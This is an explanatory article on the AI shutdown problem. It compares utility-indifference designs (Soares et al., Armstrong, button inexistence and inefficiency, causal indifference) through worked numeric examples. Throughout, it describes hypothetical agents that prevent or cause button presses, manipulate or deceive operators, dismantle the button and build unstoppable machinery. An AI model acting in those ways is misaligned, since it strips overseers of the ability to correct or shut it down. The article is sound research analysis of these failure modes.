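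An agent can manage the news without any correction term. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes a design that always gives U_N a weight of 0.75 and U_S a weight of 0.25, whatever the real chance of a press. It averages U_N over the cases without a press and U_S over the cases with one. This agent would build the stoppable machinery, which scores 75, rather than the unstoppable kind, which scores 75.75 − 250 = −174.25. But if an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting Earth, a disaster under U_N, the agent seizes the button and commits to pressing it if and only if the asteroid strikes. No case without a press then includes a strike, so the agent acts as if it had reduced the chance of a strike from 99% to 25%. The design fails because it averages U_N over only the unpressed cases, as the 2015 proposal also does.

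### Good news, and the people who press

The agent also has a reason to prevent presses that follow good news. Suppose an arm already in place will press the button if the coin lands heads. If the agent leaves the arm there, all the cases without a press are tails, and v_N is 0. If the agent removes the arm, v_N rises to 5. The agent therefore removes the arm whenever doing so loses less than 5 in utility, which violates D2.

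Programmers can take the place of the arm. In the following table, they press the button half the time overall, but their habits differ.

| Programmers' habit | Chance of a press | v_N |
|---|---|---|
| Press after 3 in 4 heads and 1 in 4 tails | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Press after half of the heads and half of the tails | 0.5 | 5 |
| Press after 1 in 4 heads and 3 in 4 tails | 0.5 | 7.5 |

The agent gains by changing the programmers' habit from the first row to the last, even though they press just as often. The first row is also likely if U_N is badly flawed, because the outcomes it ranks very highly may be the ones that alarm the programmers most, making them likely to press the button. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent that foresees this has an incentive to modify the programmers so they no longer react this way.

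Operators who reliably press the button can also make the agent ignore harm. *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* describes a case in which someone presses the button every time the agent tries to kill a person. The cases that count towards v_N then contain no killings, so the agent acts as if people could not be killed. On the building site, if the operators always press the button when a crane is about to hit somebody, the agent plans its crane movements as if nobody could be hit. It does not aim to hurt anyone, but it will not slow the crane to avoid injuries, even if U_N heavily penalizes them.

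The agent also does not need access to the button. Soares and colleagues point out that it could precommit to doing something destructive whenever events go badly, so that the programmers shut it down. In the coin case, the agent could build a device that floods the laboratory if the coin lands tails. If the programmers always respond by pressing the button, the flood is never counted in v_N, and the plan is worth 10, the same as building the arm.

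A penalty for flooding in U_N counts only when the programmers fail to respond. Suppose that they never press after heads and press after 90% of floods, and that a flood after tails has a U_N of −D. In 100 typical runs there are then 50 unpressed heads and 5 unpressed floods, so

v_N(flood) = (50 × 10 − 5 × D)/55

This is greater than the 5 available from watching as long as D is below 45. If the programmers respond to 99% of floods, the limit rises to 495. The more dependable they are, the larger the penalty must be to deter the agent, and if they always respond, no penalty is large enough.

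### Disabling the button by accident

An indifferent agent may also disable the button without caring whether anyone presses it. Armstrong notes that such an agent has no motive to protect the button and may dismantle it for raw materials. Suppose the agent's work has a v_N of 10 and the copper in the button's wiring would raise this to 10.01. Taking the copper would reduce the chance of a press from 0.5 to almost zero. By Theorem 4, the agent ignores this change and takes the copper.

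The agent arguably does not violate D2 here. Its incentive is to obtain copper, and it would leave the button alone if it could get the same copper elsewhere with fewer resources. The programmers still lose their working button. D2 concerns what U gives the agent a reason to do, so a utility function can satisfy it without giving the agent any reason to be careful with the button. The agent also builds unstoppable machinery because it places no value on being able to stop it, so even a small saving in resources is enough reason to give up that ability.

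*Learning values versus indifference* describes the same weakness in agents that learn their values. An indifferent agent accepts changes to its values but is also indifferent to the learning process. An agent uncertain about its values has a reason to preserve that process, but also a reason to manipulate what it learns. Armstrong concludes that designers must combine indifference with "more active measures". He still considers it very valuable that the agent has no motive to remove a key vulnerability. In the example, moving the wiring to a place where the agent would lose more than 0.01 by reaching it would protect it. Under the plain mixture, an agent with a low enough shutdown reward would accept that loss to prevent the press.

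### Verdicts on the five desiderata

Soares and colleagues and *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* agree on four of the five desiderata.

| Desideratum | Soares and colleagues | *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1: shut down when told | Met | Met | After a press, the agent maximizes U_S |
| D2: do not prevent the press | Not met | Not met | The agent removes an arm that presses after heads |
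| D3: do not cause the press | Not met | Not met | The agent builds an arm that presses after tails |
| D4: build only successors that also obey | Not met | Not met | The agent builds unstoppable machinery to save 1 unit |
| D5: otherwise maximize U_N | Met on a suitable reading, but in an undesirable way | Not met | The agent plans as if nobody will press the button |

The 2015 verdict on D5 relies on Theorem 5, but the 2023 critics hold that the proposal fails D5 as well as D3 in the coin case. A U_N maximizer with accurate beliefs knows that the arm has no effect on the coin, so it expects a utility of 5 with or without the arm and would give up nothing to build one. The indifferent agent would give up as much as 5 units of utility to build it.

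*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* gives an example in which the agent does not influence the button. An agent whose U_N counts paperclips can take a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the button and destroys a million if somebody does. The 2015 agent accepts the bet however likely a press is. This is a serious failure if D5 requires the agent to pursue U_N using the real probabilities. Theorem 5 remains correct, but the U_N maximizer it describes is certain that nobody will press the button, so it would accept the same bet.

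## What should the agent do before the button is pressed? Two readings, D5 and D5*

The fifth desideratum requires the agent to maximize U_N before the press but does not specify which cases to average over when computing expected U_N. In the 2015 proposal, the agent averages over only the cases without a press. *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* offers two replacements. Under D5, the base-agent reading, the agent ranks its first actions as an agent would in a world with no button. Under D5*, the dead-button reading, it ranks them as a U_N maximizer unaffected by the button would in the real world. Both readings remove the agent's reason to build the arm in the coin case, but neither gives it a reason to keep its machinery stoppable.

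### Why another formula for U would not help

The physicist Max Tegmark asked Fallenstein whether the 2015 proposal failed because of its particular way of combining U_N and U_S, or whether every utility function that makes an agent maximize U_N until the button is pressed and U_S afterwards would fail in the same way, including non-linear combinations. Soares and colleagues had said only that perhaps no simple combination of the form they tried would work.

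Fallenstein answered that the question was either trivial or underspecified. In the three-step model, a policy describes everything the agent does, and consists of a first action and a rule that gives a second action for each observation. Fallenstein saw only one reasonable rule, which is to take the second action that U_S ranks highest after a press and the one that U_N ranks highest otherwise. For the first action, the 2015 formalization selects the one with the highest v_N, the expected U_N given no press, which fixes the whole policy. Many utility functions produce this same policy. Doubling U, for example, changes none of the agent's choices.

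In the coin case, this policy is to build the arm, shut down after tails and carry on after heads. An agent that only watched the coin would have a v_N of 5 instead of 10, so by the 2015 definition it would not be maximizing U_N. No combination of U_N and U_S can satisfy that definition and also leave the arm unbuilt.

The proof is short because the definition already contains the conclusion. A different definition might avoid the bad behaviour, but Fallenstein regarded deciding which definitions are acceptable as a philosophical question that no theorem can settle.

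### Armstrong's variant

One alternative was already available. Armstrong had pointed out to Fallenstein that his original method relied on a chance event, as in the detonator example, and that the 2015 version had dropped it. In Fallenstein's reconstruction, the shutdown signal travels along a wire that almost never fails, and the agent changes to U_S only if somebody presses the button and the signal gets through:

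U = U_N if nobody presses the button, or if the signal fails

U = U_S − E[U_S given a press and a working signal ; a₁] + E[U_N given a press and a failed signal ; a₁] if somebody presses and the signal gets through

The penalty does the same job as before, but the bonus is now the U_N that the agent expects when somebody does press but the wire fails and the agent keeps working. The expected utility of a first action becomes

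E[U ; a₁] = p(no press ; a₁) · v_N(a₁) + p(press ; a₁) · E[U_N given a press and a failed signal ; a₁]

If the agent builds the arm in the coin example, half the time the coin lands heads and the button isn't pressed, which is worth 10. The other half of the time it lands tails and the button is pressed, and a failed signal would then leave the agent with a U_N of 0. The total is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as for watching. Fallenstein found no way for this agent to manage the news as long as it cannot influence the wire, but had no proof that none exists. If it can influence the wire, it can manage the news again by buying a lottery ticket, making sure that somebody presses the button, and rigging the wire to fail only if the ticket wins. The bonus is then calculated only from cases in which the ticket wins.

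Even when the wire is reliable, the agent plans as if the signal never gets through after a press. Fallenstein imagines it offering a businessperson a bet in which the agent makes sure somebody presses the button. If the signal gets through, the agent hands over everything it owns, and if the signal fails, it receives ten times as much. Suppose U_N counts assets and the agent owns 10. The formula values the bet at 110 and refusing it at 10, so the agent takes the bet and almost certainly loses everything. The bet also gives it a reason to cause a press, which violates D3.

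Published descriptions differ on which fault this variant avoids. Soares and colleagues write that Armstrong's version averts the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour (D4), while Fallenstein credits it with averting the lottery problem (D3). The formula above supports Fallenstein's account. It subtracts the average of U_S from U_S, so the loss of 1,000 in the machinery case disappears, and the agent still prefers unstoppable machinery at 101 to stoppable machinery at 100. Fallenstein presented the formula only as closer to Armstrong's proposal than the 2015 version was, so the 2015 paper may describe a different construction. In both accounts, the agent accepts bad bets.

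### The base agent and the fly on the button

*Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* introduces the choice of definition with an example. An agent's goal is to kill a fly in a room, and the fly lands on the shutdown button. Swatting the fly would also press the button. D3 seems to forbid swatting it, while the fifth desideratum seems to require it.

According to the post, the agent should swat the fly. It would have swatted the fly anywhere else in the room, so the button has given it no additional reason to act. On this view, D3 forbids the agent from having more reason than usual to press the button, or from pressing it for the sake of what follows, but not every action that happens to press it. The post says that the agent could first drive the fly off the button, but describes this as contrary to the spirit of the fifth desideratum.

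The post defines "more than usual" by comparison with a base agent that maximizes U_N in a world without a button. The new agent has a button, but both agents can choose from the same list of actions because each action is a set of instructions to the agent's body. For example, "press the button" is a series of arm movements, which the base agent can make over an empty table.

This comparison turns D2 and D3 into conditions on pairs of first actions. Suppose the base agent prefers one action and the new agent prefers the other. If the new agent's choice makes a press more likely, it violates what the post calls D2, and if it makes a press less likely, it violates what the post calls D3. These labels reverse the 2015 order, in which D2 concerns preventing the press and D3 concerns causing it. What follows uses the 2015 order.

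An agent that meets both D2 and D3 can rank two actions differently from the base agent only if both actions carry exactly the same chance of a button press. The post argues that exact equality never occurs in practice, so the agent must rank all its actions as the base agent does, which is what D5 requires. D5* is weaker because it only requires the agent to act as if it were maximizing U_N in the world that contains the button.

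The exception for equal chances can matter more than the post suggests. The 2015 agent has an incentive to make programmers who press the button mostly after heads press it mostly after tails instead, even if the overall chance of a press stays the same. The base agent is indifferent between the two habits. Because the chance doesn't change, the formal versions of D2 and D3 permit this manipulation, and only D5 rules it out.

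The post leaves D4 aside. It accepts the 2015 paper's remark that exact maximization of U_N conflicts with D4, and both of its designs aim at exact maximization.

### Button inexistence

The first design, button inexistence, meets D5 by making the new agent's expected utility equal to the base agent's. Let B(a₁) be the expected U_N of the base agent after a first action a₁. The goal is

E[U ; a₁] = B(a₁)

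for every first action. A correction to U_S alone, chosen to match the unpressed cases as in 2015, does not achieve this, because v_N can differ from B. The arm in the coin case has a v_N of 10, but in a world without a button it comes down on nothing, and its B is 5. Correcting both cases solves the problem:

U = U_N + B(a₁) − v_N(a₁) if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + B(a₁) − v_S(a₁) if somebody does

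The agent expects v_N + B − v_N = B given no press, and v_S + B − v_S = B given a press. If p is the chance of a press, the overall expectation is (1 − p) · B + p · B = B, so neither the chance of a press nor the mix of cases in which it happens affects the ranking.

As in the 2015 formula, the corrections depend only on the first action, so the agent still shuts down after a press and pursues U_N otherwise. This design can also score an action that makes a press certain, which the 2015 formula cannot do because v_N would have no cases to average over. B is still defined for such an action, and the correction for the case that never occurs can take any value.

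With the arm, the agent gets 10 − 5 = 5 after heads. If U_S assigns 0 to shutting down, the agent gets 0 + 5 = 5 after tails. Watching the coin is also worth 5, so the agent would not give up anything to build the arm.

The hard part is finding B. Designers must simulate an agent in a world that does not exist and decide what that world contains. Suppose a warehouse robot's shortest route crosses the spot where the button's pedestal stands. The base world has no pedestal, so B ranks that route first, and the real robot drives into the pedestal. The designers could put a dummy pedestal in the base world, but they would also have to decide whether people there push the dummy and what those people do when nothing happens. *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* concedes that it is unclear how an agent built to succeed without a button would act once the button is there.

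The post considers two ways an agent might acquire its goal. If a future system can read a formal goal and maximize it directly, designers could simply specify that it should act like the base agent. If it has to learn the goal from rewarded examples, designers need usable estimates of every quantity in the formula and a way to keep the agent from doing damage while it learns. The post offers no training method for button inexistence. It turns instead to D5*, which it calls less satisfying, because D5* is easier to learn.

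### Button inefficiency

The second design, button inefficiency, stays in the real world. Let w_N(a₁) be the U_N that the agent would have obtained, on average over the cases with a press, if no signal had reached it and it had gone on working. The combined function is

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + w_N(a₁) − v_S(a₁) if somebody does

Given a press, the agent expects v_S + w_N − v_S = w_N, so

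E[U ; a₁] = (1 − p) · v_N(a₁) + p · w_N(a₁)

This is the average of U_N over all cases, pressed and unpressed, for an agent that never receives the signal, so a U_N maximizer with a dead button would maximize it, as D5* requires. The only change from the 2015 version is that w_N replaces v_N in the correction.

In the coin case, the arm presses the button only after the coin lands tails. Without the signal, the agent would have carried on in a world where the coin landed tails, so w_N is 0. Building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the agent watches, the programmers' rare presses are independent of the coin, so v_N and w_N are both 5, and watching is also worth 5.

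This agent is not indifferent in the 2015 sense, because with the arm in place it expects 10 without a press and 0 after one. But it has no reason to disable the arm, since the coin would still land tails half the time. Button inefficiency compensates the agent for what it would have achieved in the same circumstances without the signal, not for what it achieves in the unpressed cases.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's correction for a scheduled change of reward function also starts from the history that actually occurred, but a press, unlike a scheduled change, can depend on the people watching the agent. Armstrong's variant is closer still, because it takes the same quantity from the rare cases in which the wire really fails. In replies below *Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility*, its author says the new designs differ from older indifference methods, which all make the agent act as if nobody could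 press the button. This is true of the 2015 proposal, but Armstrong's variant makes the agent act as if the signal could not get through, much as D5* does.

Armstrong's variant and D5* therefore share a weakness. The formula for w_N assumes that the agent keeps working after a press, although it actually shuts down. Suppose somebody offers the agent a bet in which it gains 100 if it is still running an hour after a press and loses 10 if it is not. The agent will lose this bet whenever the button is pressed, but the calculation of w_N counts it as a win. Accepting the bet even gives the agent a reason to cause the press.

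*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) applies a related idea to AI systems in training, where a partly learned goal can give a system reason to resist further updates to it. Its method elicits predictions of the reward an agent would receive if it could prevent an update without penalty. The agent's score then depends on what it would have earned without the update, just as w_N depends on what it would have earned without the signal.

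Neither button inexistence nor button inefficiency fixes the D4 failure. In both, v_S cancels, so how badly things go after a press doesn't affect the first action. In the machinery case, unstoppable machinery has a U_N of 101 and stoppable machinery has 100, whether the button is absent or dead, so both agents build the unstoppable kind.

### A case that separates D5 from D5*

The coin and machinery cases give the same results under D5 and D5* because, in both cases, pressing the button does not itself change anything that U_N counts. In the following example, which is not from the published proposals, it does.

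An agent manages a warehouse, and its U_N is the value of the stock at the end of the day. If it works and leaves the people around it alone, the stock will be worth 20 unless they press the button, which they do with probability 0.5. Whenever they press it, they also scrap stock worth 10 as a precaution. The agent can instead spend part of the day persuading them not to press, which always succeeds and leaves the stock worth 19.

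Under D5*, the agent imagines a dead button. People still press it half the time and still scrap the stock, so doing nothing is worth

0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 10 = 15

Persuasion is worth 19, and the agent talks the people out of pressing the button. Under D5, the agent imagines a world without a button, where nobody scraps stock because of a press. Doing nothing is then worth 20 and persuasion 19, so the agent leaves the people alone.

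The D5* agent wants to protect the stock, not to avoid being shut down. If it could lock the stockroom at a cost of 0.5, it would prefer that and leave the decision about the button alone. But persuasion is its best option here, so it uses persuasion and violates D2. The agent can also have an incentive to cause a press. If the people added stock worth 10 whenever they pressed the button, doing nothing would be worth 25, and an agent that could guarantee a press at a cost of 1 would get 29 and violate D3.

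A press in real life is likely to have other consequences, such as an inspection, a cancelled order or a repair. D5* gives the agent a reason to care about all of them. D5 removes that reason, but it does so by making the agent ignore real consequences, which can lead to large losses. The paperclip bet, for example, gains one paperclip without a press and loses a million with one. The D5 agent chooses as if there were no button, so it accepts. With a 0.5 chance of a press, the D5* agent values the bet at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −499,999.5 and refuses.

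| Case and first action | 2015 proposal | D5 | D5* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: watch | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Coin: build the arm | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Stock: do nothing | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Stock: prevent the press | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Paperclip bet: refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclip bet: accept | 1 | 1 | −499,999.5 |
| Machinery: stoppable | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Machinery: unstoppable | 101 | 101 | 101 |

The 2015 agent does well in the stock case because it ignores everything that happens when somebody presses the button, including the scrapping. D5 is the better reading if the aim is to keep the agent from interfering with the people at the button, while D5* is better if the aim is competent work in a world where people press buttons.

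### Training with a tampered button

*Improvement on MIRI's Corrigibility* also proposes a way to train an agent to meet D5*. The post assumes that the agent learns of a button press through a dedicated input, a single bit that switches on when the signal arrives. The agent observes whatever the base agent would observe, plus this bit. If the agent had to detect the press from its cameras and other sensors, the designers would have to define what counts as a press.

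The bit lets the trainers measure w_N. They cut the cable, so a person can press the button without the agent receiving the signal. The agent keeps pursuing U_N, and the trainers record how much it achieves. These are real cases in which somebody chose to press, as the definition of w_N requires. The agent must learn to respond to the bit rather than to the sight of a person pressing the button, even though the two usually occur together.

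People often press because they want to stop something harmful, and the trainers cannot let the harm happen just to measure the resulting U_N. The post therefore has a person judge each situation as it arises. If it looks dangerous, the person presses the real button and the agent shuts down. Otherwise, they press the tampered one. For the dangerous cases, the trainers replace the unknown U_N with a fixed negative number. Suppose 2 in 10 presses happen in dangerous situations, the fixed number is −50, and the agent averages 6 in the other cases. The estimate of w_N is then 0.2 × (−50) + 0.8 × 6 = −5.2.

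The scheme depends on five assumptions:

1. Every observation falls into a definite class, according to whether somebody has pressed the button and whether the situation is dangerous.
2. People always press in dangerous situations.
3. In a dangerous situation, U_N does not depend on the agent's second action, so the trainers can assign a value without letting the agent continue.
4. The agent's other observations follow the same distribution whether the button is real or tampered.
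5. The best second action under U_S is always easy to identify, for example because it is always to shut down.

The post describes the fourth assumption as extremely restrictive, since people usually react differently to a machine that stops and one that does not. Their reaction can distort what the agent learns. In the warehouse, suppose that people who press the button and see the agent carry on become alarmed and destroy all the stock. The trainers then record a w_N of 0 instead of 10, and doing nothing appears to be worth 10 instead of 15. The agent would now give up almost half of the original 20 to prevent a press. The assumption also relies on the agent acting and observing in separate turns, as it does in the model. A machine that acts continuously would give people time to notice that the button had failed.

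Another problem is that the fixed number for dangerous cases gives all dangerous outcomes the same value, so the agent has no reason to choose the less harmful one. The post calls this the "Bad or Worst dilemma" and leaves it unsolved. Its example is an agent that can save 10 people or 20 and might save only the 10.

The number also gives the agent a reason to hide danger. Suppose a flawed U_N assigns 30 to an outcome that people would find alarming. If the person recognizes the danger, the agent's score includes −50. If the agent makes the situation look harmless, its score includes 30 instead, so deceiving the person is worth 80. The post admits that a superintelligent agent could trick people this way. It replies that people need to make these judgments only during training, which should happen before the agent becomes that capable, and that the trained behaviour will hopefully persist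 afterwards.

The post justifies the negative number by saying that, realistically, U_N gives the agent no incentive to do harm. One commenter could not see what this meant or how it was relevant. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the purpose of the button, which is there because U_N may be wrong. If U_N does reward harm, the negative number makes the agent safer, but the agent then no longer ranks its actions by U_N, so it does not meet D5*.

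Even without dangerous cases, the trainers would need exact averages. If they overestimate w_N by 2 for every action, each press gives the agent 2 more than it should, and an action that raises the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9 gains 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. An underestimate of the same size rewards preventing the press. The post notes that inexact estimates could bias the agent and lists approximate corrigibility as a topic for further research. It reports no training runs, so it doesn't show how large these errors would be in practice.

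## Does causal reasoning repair the proposal?

Causal reasoning repairs the 2015 proposal in both test cases. It removes the agent's reason to build the arm in the coin case and, with suitable weights, gives the agent a reason to keep its machinery stoppable. But the agent then plans as if nothing could affect the button, not even the people who are supposed to press it, and this leads to new mistakes.

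### Learning that the button is up, or holding it up

A falling barometer is a sign of a coming storm, but pushing the needle down does not cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks this difference with the do operator. Conditioning on "no press" keeps only the cases in which the button was not pressed, and those cases carry information about whatever causes presses. The expression do(no press) instead describes a world in which an outside intervention sets the button to unpressed, regardless of its usual causes. The intervention changes only the button and its effects, leaving those causes as they were.

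Suppose the agent in the coin case builds the arm, and the coin lands heads in four of eight runs. In the four tails runs, the arm presses the button. If we learn that the button was not pressed, only the four heads runs remain, and their average U_N is 10. If an outside force instead holds the button up in every run, the arm cannot press it after tails, and all eight runs count. The average is then (4 × 10 + 4 × 0)/8 = 5, the same as when the agent watches the coin.

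Using the do operator only in the correction is not enough. In the comments on *A shutdown problem proposal*, a forum post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, one reader quotes an earlier formula by Soares:

U = U_N + E[U_S ; do(press)] if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + E[U_N ; do(no press)] if somebody does

Suppose shutting down scores 0 under U_S. With the arm, the agent gets 10 + 0 after heads and 0 + 5 after tails, an average of 7.5. Watching is worth 5, so the agent still builds the arm. The amount added after tails is now correct, but the 10 after heads still comes from a case that the arm selected.

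### Fixed weights and stable actions

The do operator also fixes the asteroid problem in the fixed-weight design from Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which weights U_N at 0.75 and U_S at 0.25 whatever the real chance of a press. Suppose an asteroid has a 99% chance of hitting, U_N is 100 if it misses and 0 if it hits, and shutting down scores 0 under U_S. If presses are independent of the asteroid, the agent's score is 0.75. Committing to press the button exactly when the asteroid hits raises the score to 75, because the asteroid then always misses in the cases where the button isn't pressed. If do(no press) replaced the ordinary condition, that plan would still score 0.75, so the agent would gain nothing from it.

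The AI researchers Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed replacing the arbitrary 0.25 with the real chance of a press. That chance depends on what the agent does, so the agent looks for a stable action, meaning one that ranks highest when the chance of a press is fixed at the value this action produces. Arbital first considers a version of this rule that uses ordinary conditioning and argues that it may have no solution.

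Arbital's argument, again about the asteroid, requires U_S to count a hit as bad too. Suppose both utility functions give 100 for a miss and 0 for a hit. If the agent treats the chance of a press as fixed at p, pressing only after a hit scores 100(1 − p), and pressing only after a miss scores 100p. At p = 0.1, pressing only after a hit is better, scoring 90 against 10. But this plan raises the real chance of a press to 0.99, and at that value pressing only after a miss is better, scoring 99 against 1. Switching to that plan lowers the chance to 0.01, which makes pressing only after a hit better again, so neither plan is stable.

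### Olah and Taylor's causal rule

The rule in Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* uses the do operator and lets the agent randomize. A stable solution then always exists, by Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The proof works because, when an intervention sets the button, the score of a random mixture of actions is the average of their separate scores. This does not hold when scores are averaged over only the cases where the button is unpressed.

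Taylor illustrates the rule with a game of four actions. U counts paperclips if nobody presses the button and rewards shutting down if somebody does.

| Action | What really happens to the button | U if set to unpressed | U if set to pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | Nobody presses it | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | The agent presses it | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | People press it | 10 | 0 |
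| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | Nobody can press it | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, and the agent would have done better to shut down. If it shuts down, nobody presses the button, and it would have done better to make paperclips. The only solution is to choose between these two actions at random with equal odds. The chance of a press is then 0.5 and both actions score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it.

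The agent leaves the button alone but performs very badly. Half the time it shuts down although nobody asked it to, and earns 0. The other half, it makes paperclips and people press the button, so it again earns 0. The rule assigns this policy a value of 5 because it treats the press as independent of the action. Destroying the button would actually have earned 9.

A ten-step version has the same problem. People press the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, and the agent can see them do it. According to a commenter's calculation, the agent should keep making paperclips with probability 5/9 and shut down at the start with probability 4/9. The rule assigns this policy a value of 50/9, about 5.6, but the policy actually earns 10/9, about 1.1. An agent that often stops work before anybody presses the button does not meet D5 on either reading.

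### Causal indifference

Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, analyses a design whose weights the designers can fix in advance. A three-sided die decides whether a hidden mechanism interferes with the button. With a very small probability, the mechanism holds the button up. With the same small probability, it pushes the button down. The rest of the time it does nothing, and people press the button or not as usual. The agent can see the button but not the die. Its utility function is

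U = q · U_N if the mechanism holds the button up

U = (1 − q) · U_S if the mechanism pushes it down

U = 0 if the mechanism does nothing

Here q is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Both interventions are equally rare, so their probability doesn't affect the ranking, and the agent chooses the first action with the highest value of

q · E[U_N ; a₁, do(no press)] + (1 − q) · E[U_S ; a₁, do(press)]

The die is similar to the unreliable wire in Armstrong's variant, because in both a rare event replaces an outside intervention. When the agent sees the button go down, the only remaining possibility that affects its utility is that the mechanism pushed the button, so the agent maximizes U_S and shuts down. Before that, it has no reason to influence anyone's decision to press the button, because ordinary force on the button makes no difference in the cases that affect its utility.

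If q is 0.9, U_N has a weight of 0.9 and U_S has a weight of 0.1. In the coin case, watching scores 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and so does building the arm. If building the arm lowers U_N by even 0.1 units, its score falls to 4.41 and the agent does not build it. The agent also leaves in place an arm that presses the button after heads, although the 2015 agent would give up almost 5 units to remove it.

In the machinery case, stoppable machinery scores 100q and unstoppable machinery scores 101q − 1,000(1 − q). Stoppable machinery scores higher when

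1,000(1 − q) > q

which means that the weight on U_S, 1 − q, must exceed 1/1,001. The plain mixture of U_N and U_S had the same threshold, but there it applied to the real chance of a press, which the agent could lower by talking to the programmers. Here it applies to a weight that the agent's actions cannot change.

| First action | 2015 proposal | Fixed weights, ordinary conditioning | Causal indifference |
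|---|---|---|---|
| Coin: watch | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Coin: build the arm | 10 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Machinery: stoppable | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Machinery: unstoppable | 101 | −9.1 | −9.1 |

In the last two columns, which use weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the weights solve the machinery case and the do operator solves the coin case. The causally indifferent agent gives up 1 unit of U_N to keep its machinery stoppable, as D4 requires. Neither a base agent nor an agent with a dead button would do this, so the design meets D4 here by departing from both D5 and D5*.

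Taylor expects other departures because the agent will not know which utility function to pursue until the button's state is settled. Until then, it will gather resources and put off important decisions. On the building site, it might order materials but avoid starting any work that would be dangerous to leave half finished.

Carey and Everitt prove a more general result for a version with equal weights, in which U_S is a penalty for failing to shut down. The agent chooses a policy under which it obeys if the penalty is large enough, at least one policy would let it obey, and its plans meet Carey and Everitt's wider requirements about the human overseer. Their corresponding theorem for the 2015 proposal has to assume that the agent will still be able to obey after whichever first action it prefers, which is false in the machinery case. The causal version also drops the requirement that every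 action leave some chance of a press, because do(press) is defined even for an action that makes an ordinary press impossible.

### Who sets the weights?

The weights determine how much U_N the agent will give up to remain stoppable. At 0.9 and 0.1, it will give up to 0.1 × 1,000/0.9 ≈ 111 units to avoid the loss of 1,000 in the machinery case. This is more than the whole project is worth, so the agent would rather build nothing than build unstoppable machinery. If the loss were only 8, unstoppable machinery would score 90.9 − 0.8 = 90.1 and the agent would build it. The agent therefore keeps its machines stoppable only when the weighted harm exceeds the saving, which is weaker than D4 requires.

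The same choice affects the earlier inspection example. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss from making the first inspection and the loss it prevents are both 0.9 after weighting, so the agent would skip the inspection if the weight on U_S were any smaller. Because the scale of U_S is arbitrary, designers have to choose the scale and the weights together.

Two apparently natural choices of q bring back old problems. Taylor notes that a q very close to 1 gives a variant of utility indifference. Once the weight on U_S drops below 1/1,001, the agent builds the unstoppable machinery again. Setting q to the real chance that nobody presses the button gives Olah and Taylor's stable rule and its random shutdowns.

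### Planning around a button without causes

The causally indifferent agent ranks its actions as if the button had no connection with anyone's intention to press it. Taylor points out that it will accept bets that make sense only on this assumption. Suppose the programmers want to press the button half the time and always succeed when they try. Somebody offers the agent a bet that is settled only if the button is not pressed. The agent gains 3 units of U_N if the programmers wanted to press it and loses 1 if they did not. Under do(no press), the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent accepts. In reality, the button stays unpressed only when the programmers did not want to press it, so the agent loses 1 every time the bet is settled. The 2015 agent would refuse the bet because it averages over the cases in which the button really is not pressed.

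Taylor's other objection, which she credits to Yudkowsky, is that the agent prepares for what people would do if the button failed. In some of the worlds described by do(no press), people push the button, see nothing happen, and try to stop the agent another way (with bombs, in her example). These attempts would reduce U_N, so the agent has a reason to prevent them, perhaps by psychologically manipulating people.

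The warehouse example shows how this can lead the agent to violate D2. Suppose people try to press the button half the time and, if it doesn't work, shut the site down by force and destroy all the stock. Under do(no press), doing nothing has an expected U_N of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10. Persuading people that they have no reason to stop the agent is worth 19, so the agent persuades them. The button actually works, but now nobody presses it. Operators could promise not to use force if the button fails, but Taylor considers this brittle and unrealistic. She thinks both faults arise because the agent ignores nearly all the worlds that might be real, and she is unsure whether any form of indifference avoids this.

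The agent also ignores warnings that a press is coming. In an example from the comments on Olah and Taylor's rule, a coin lands, the agent makes a paperclip or a staple, and somebody then presses the button if the coin landed heads. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 after a press and a staple is worth 2 without one. Making a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails would earn 2.5 on average. But the agent treats the coin as irrelevant to the button, so it always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average. One commenter thinks the rule should work this way, since the coin matters only through the button. Another thinks the agent fails a further desideratum, that it should start to limit the damage when it sees people reach for the button, without trying to influence them.

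A commenter on *Stop button towards a causal solution*, which discusses a related design, imagines an extreme case of this, in which an agent prepares to kill everyone and shields its button, while disregarding people's wish to stop it because that wish has ordinary causes. The example only partly applies to Taylor's agent, which obeys a real press and gains nothing by shielding the button. But until somebody presses the button, Taylor's agent doesn't treat people's alarm as a sign that it should stop.

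How much of the equipment the agent preserves depends on where the designers place the intervention. Suppose the intervention sets the button's position, and the agent could raise U_N from 10 to 10.01 by stripping copper from the cable that connects it to the button. If continuing to run after a press scores −1,000, taking the copper lowers the agent's total from 9 to about −91, so it leaves the cable alone. But it would still dismantle the staircase that operators climb to reach the button, because the imagined press does not require anyone to climb it. If the designers instead place the intervention on the agent's own observation, the agent has no more reason to preserve the cable than the staircase.

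### Would the agent keep this way of reasoning?

An agent that can rewrite itself might not keep the special treatment of the button. According to Arbital's entry, fixed weights and stable actions are ad hoc departures from expected utility, which uses the agent's real probabilities throughout, and they could make the agent's decisions inconsistent over time. The entry also suggests that Olah and Taylor's causal rule could misbehave by giving the actual world little or no probability. Taylor looked for another rule that would stop the agent from making more paperclips after a press in the ten-step game, but found none that was stable under reflection.

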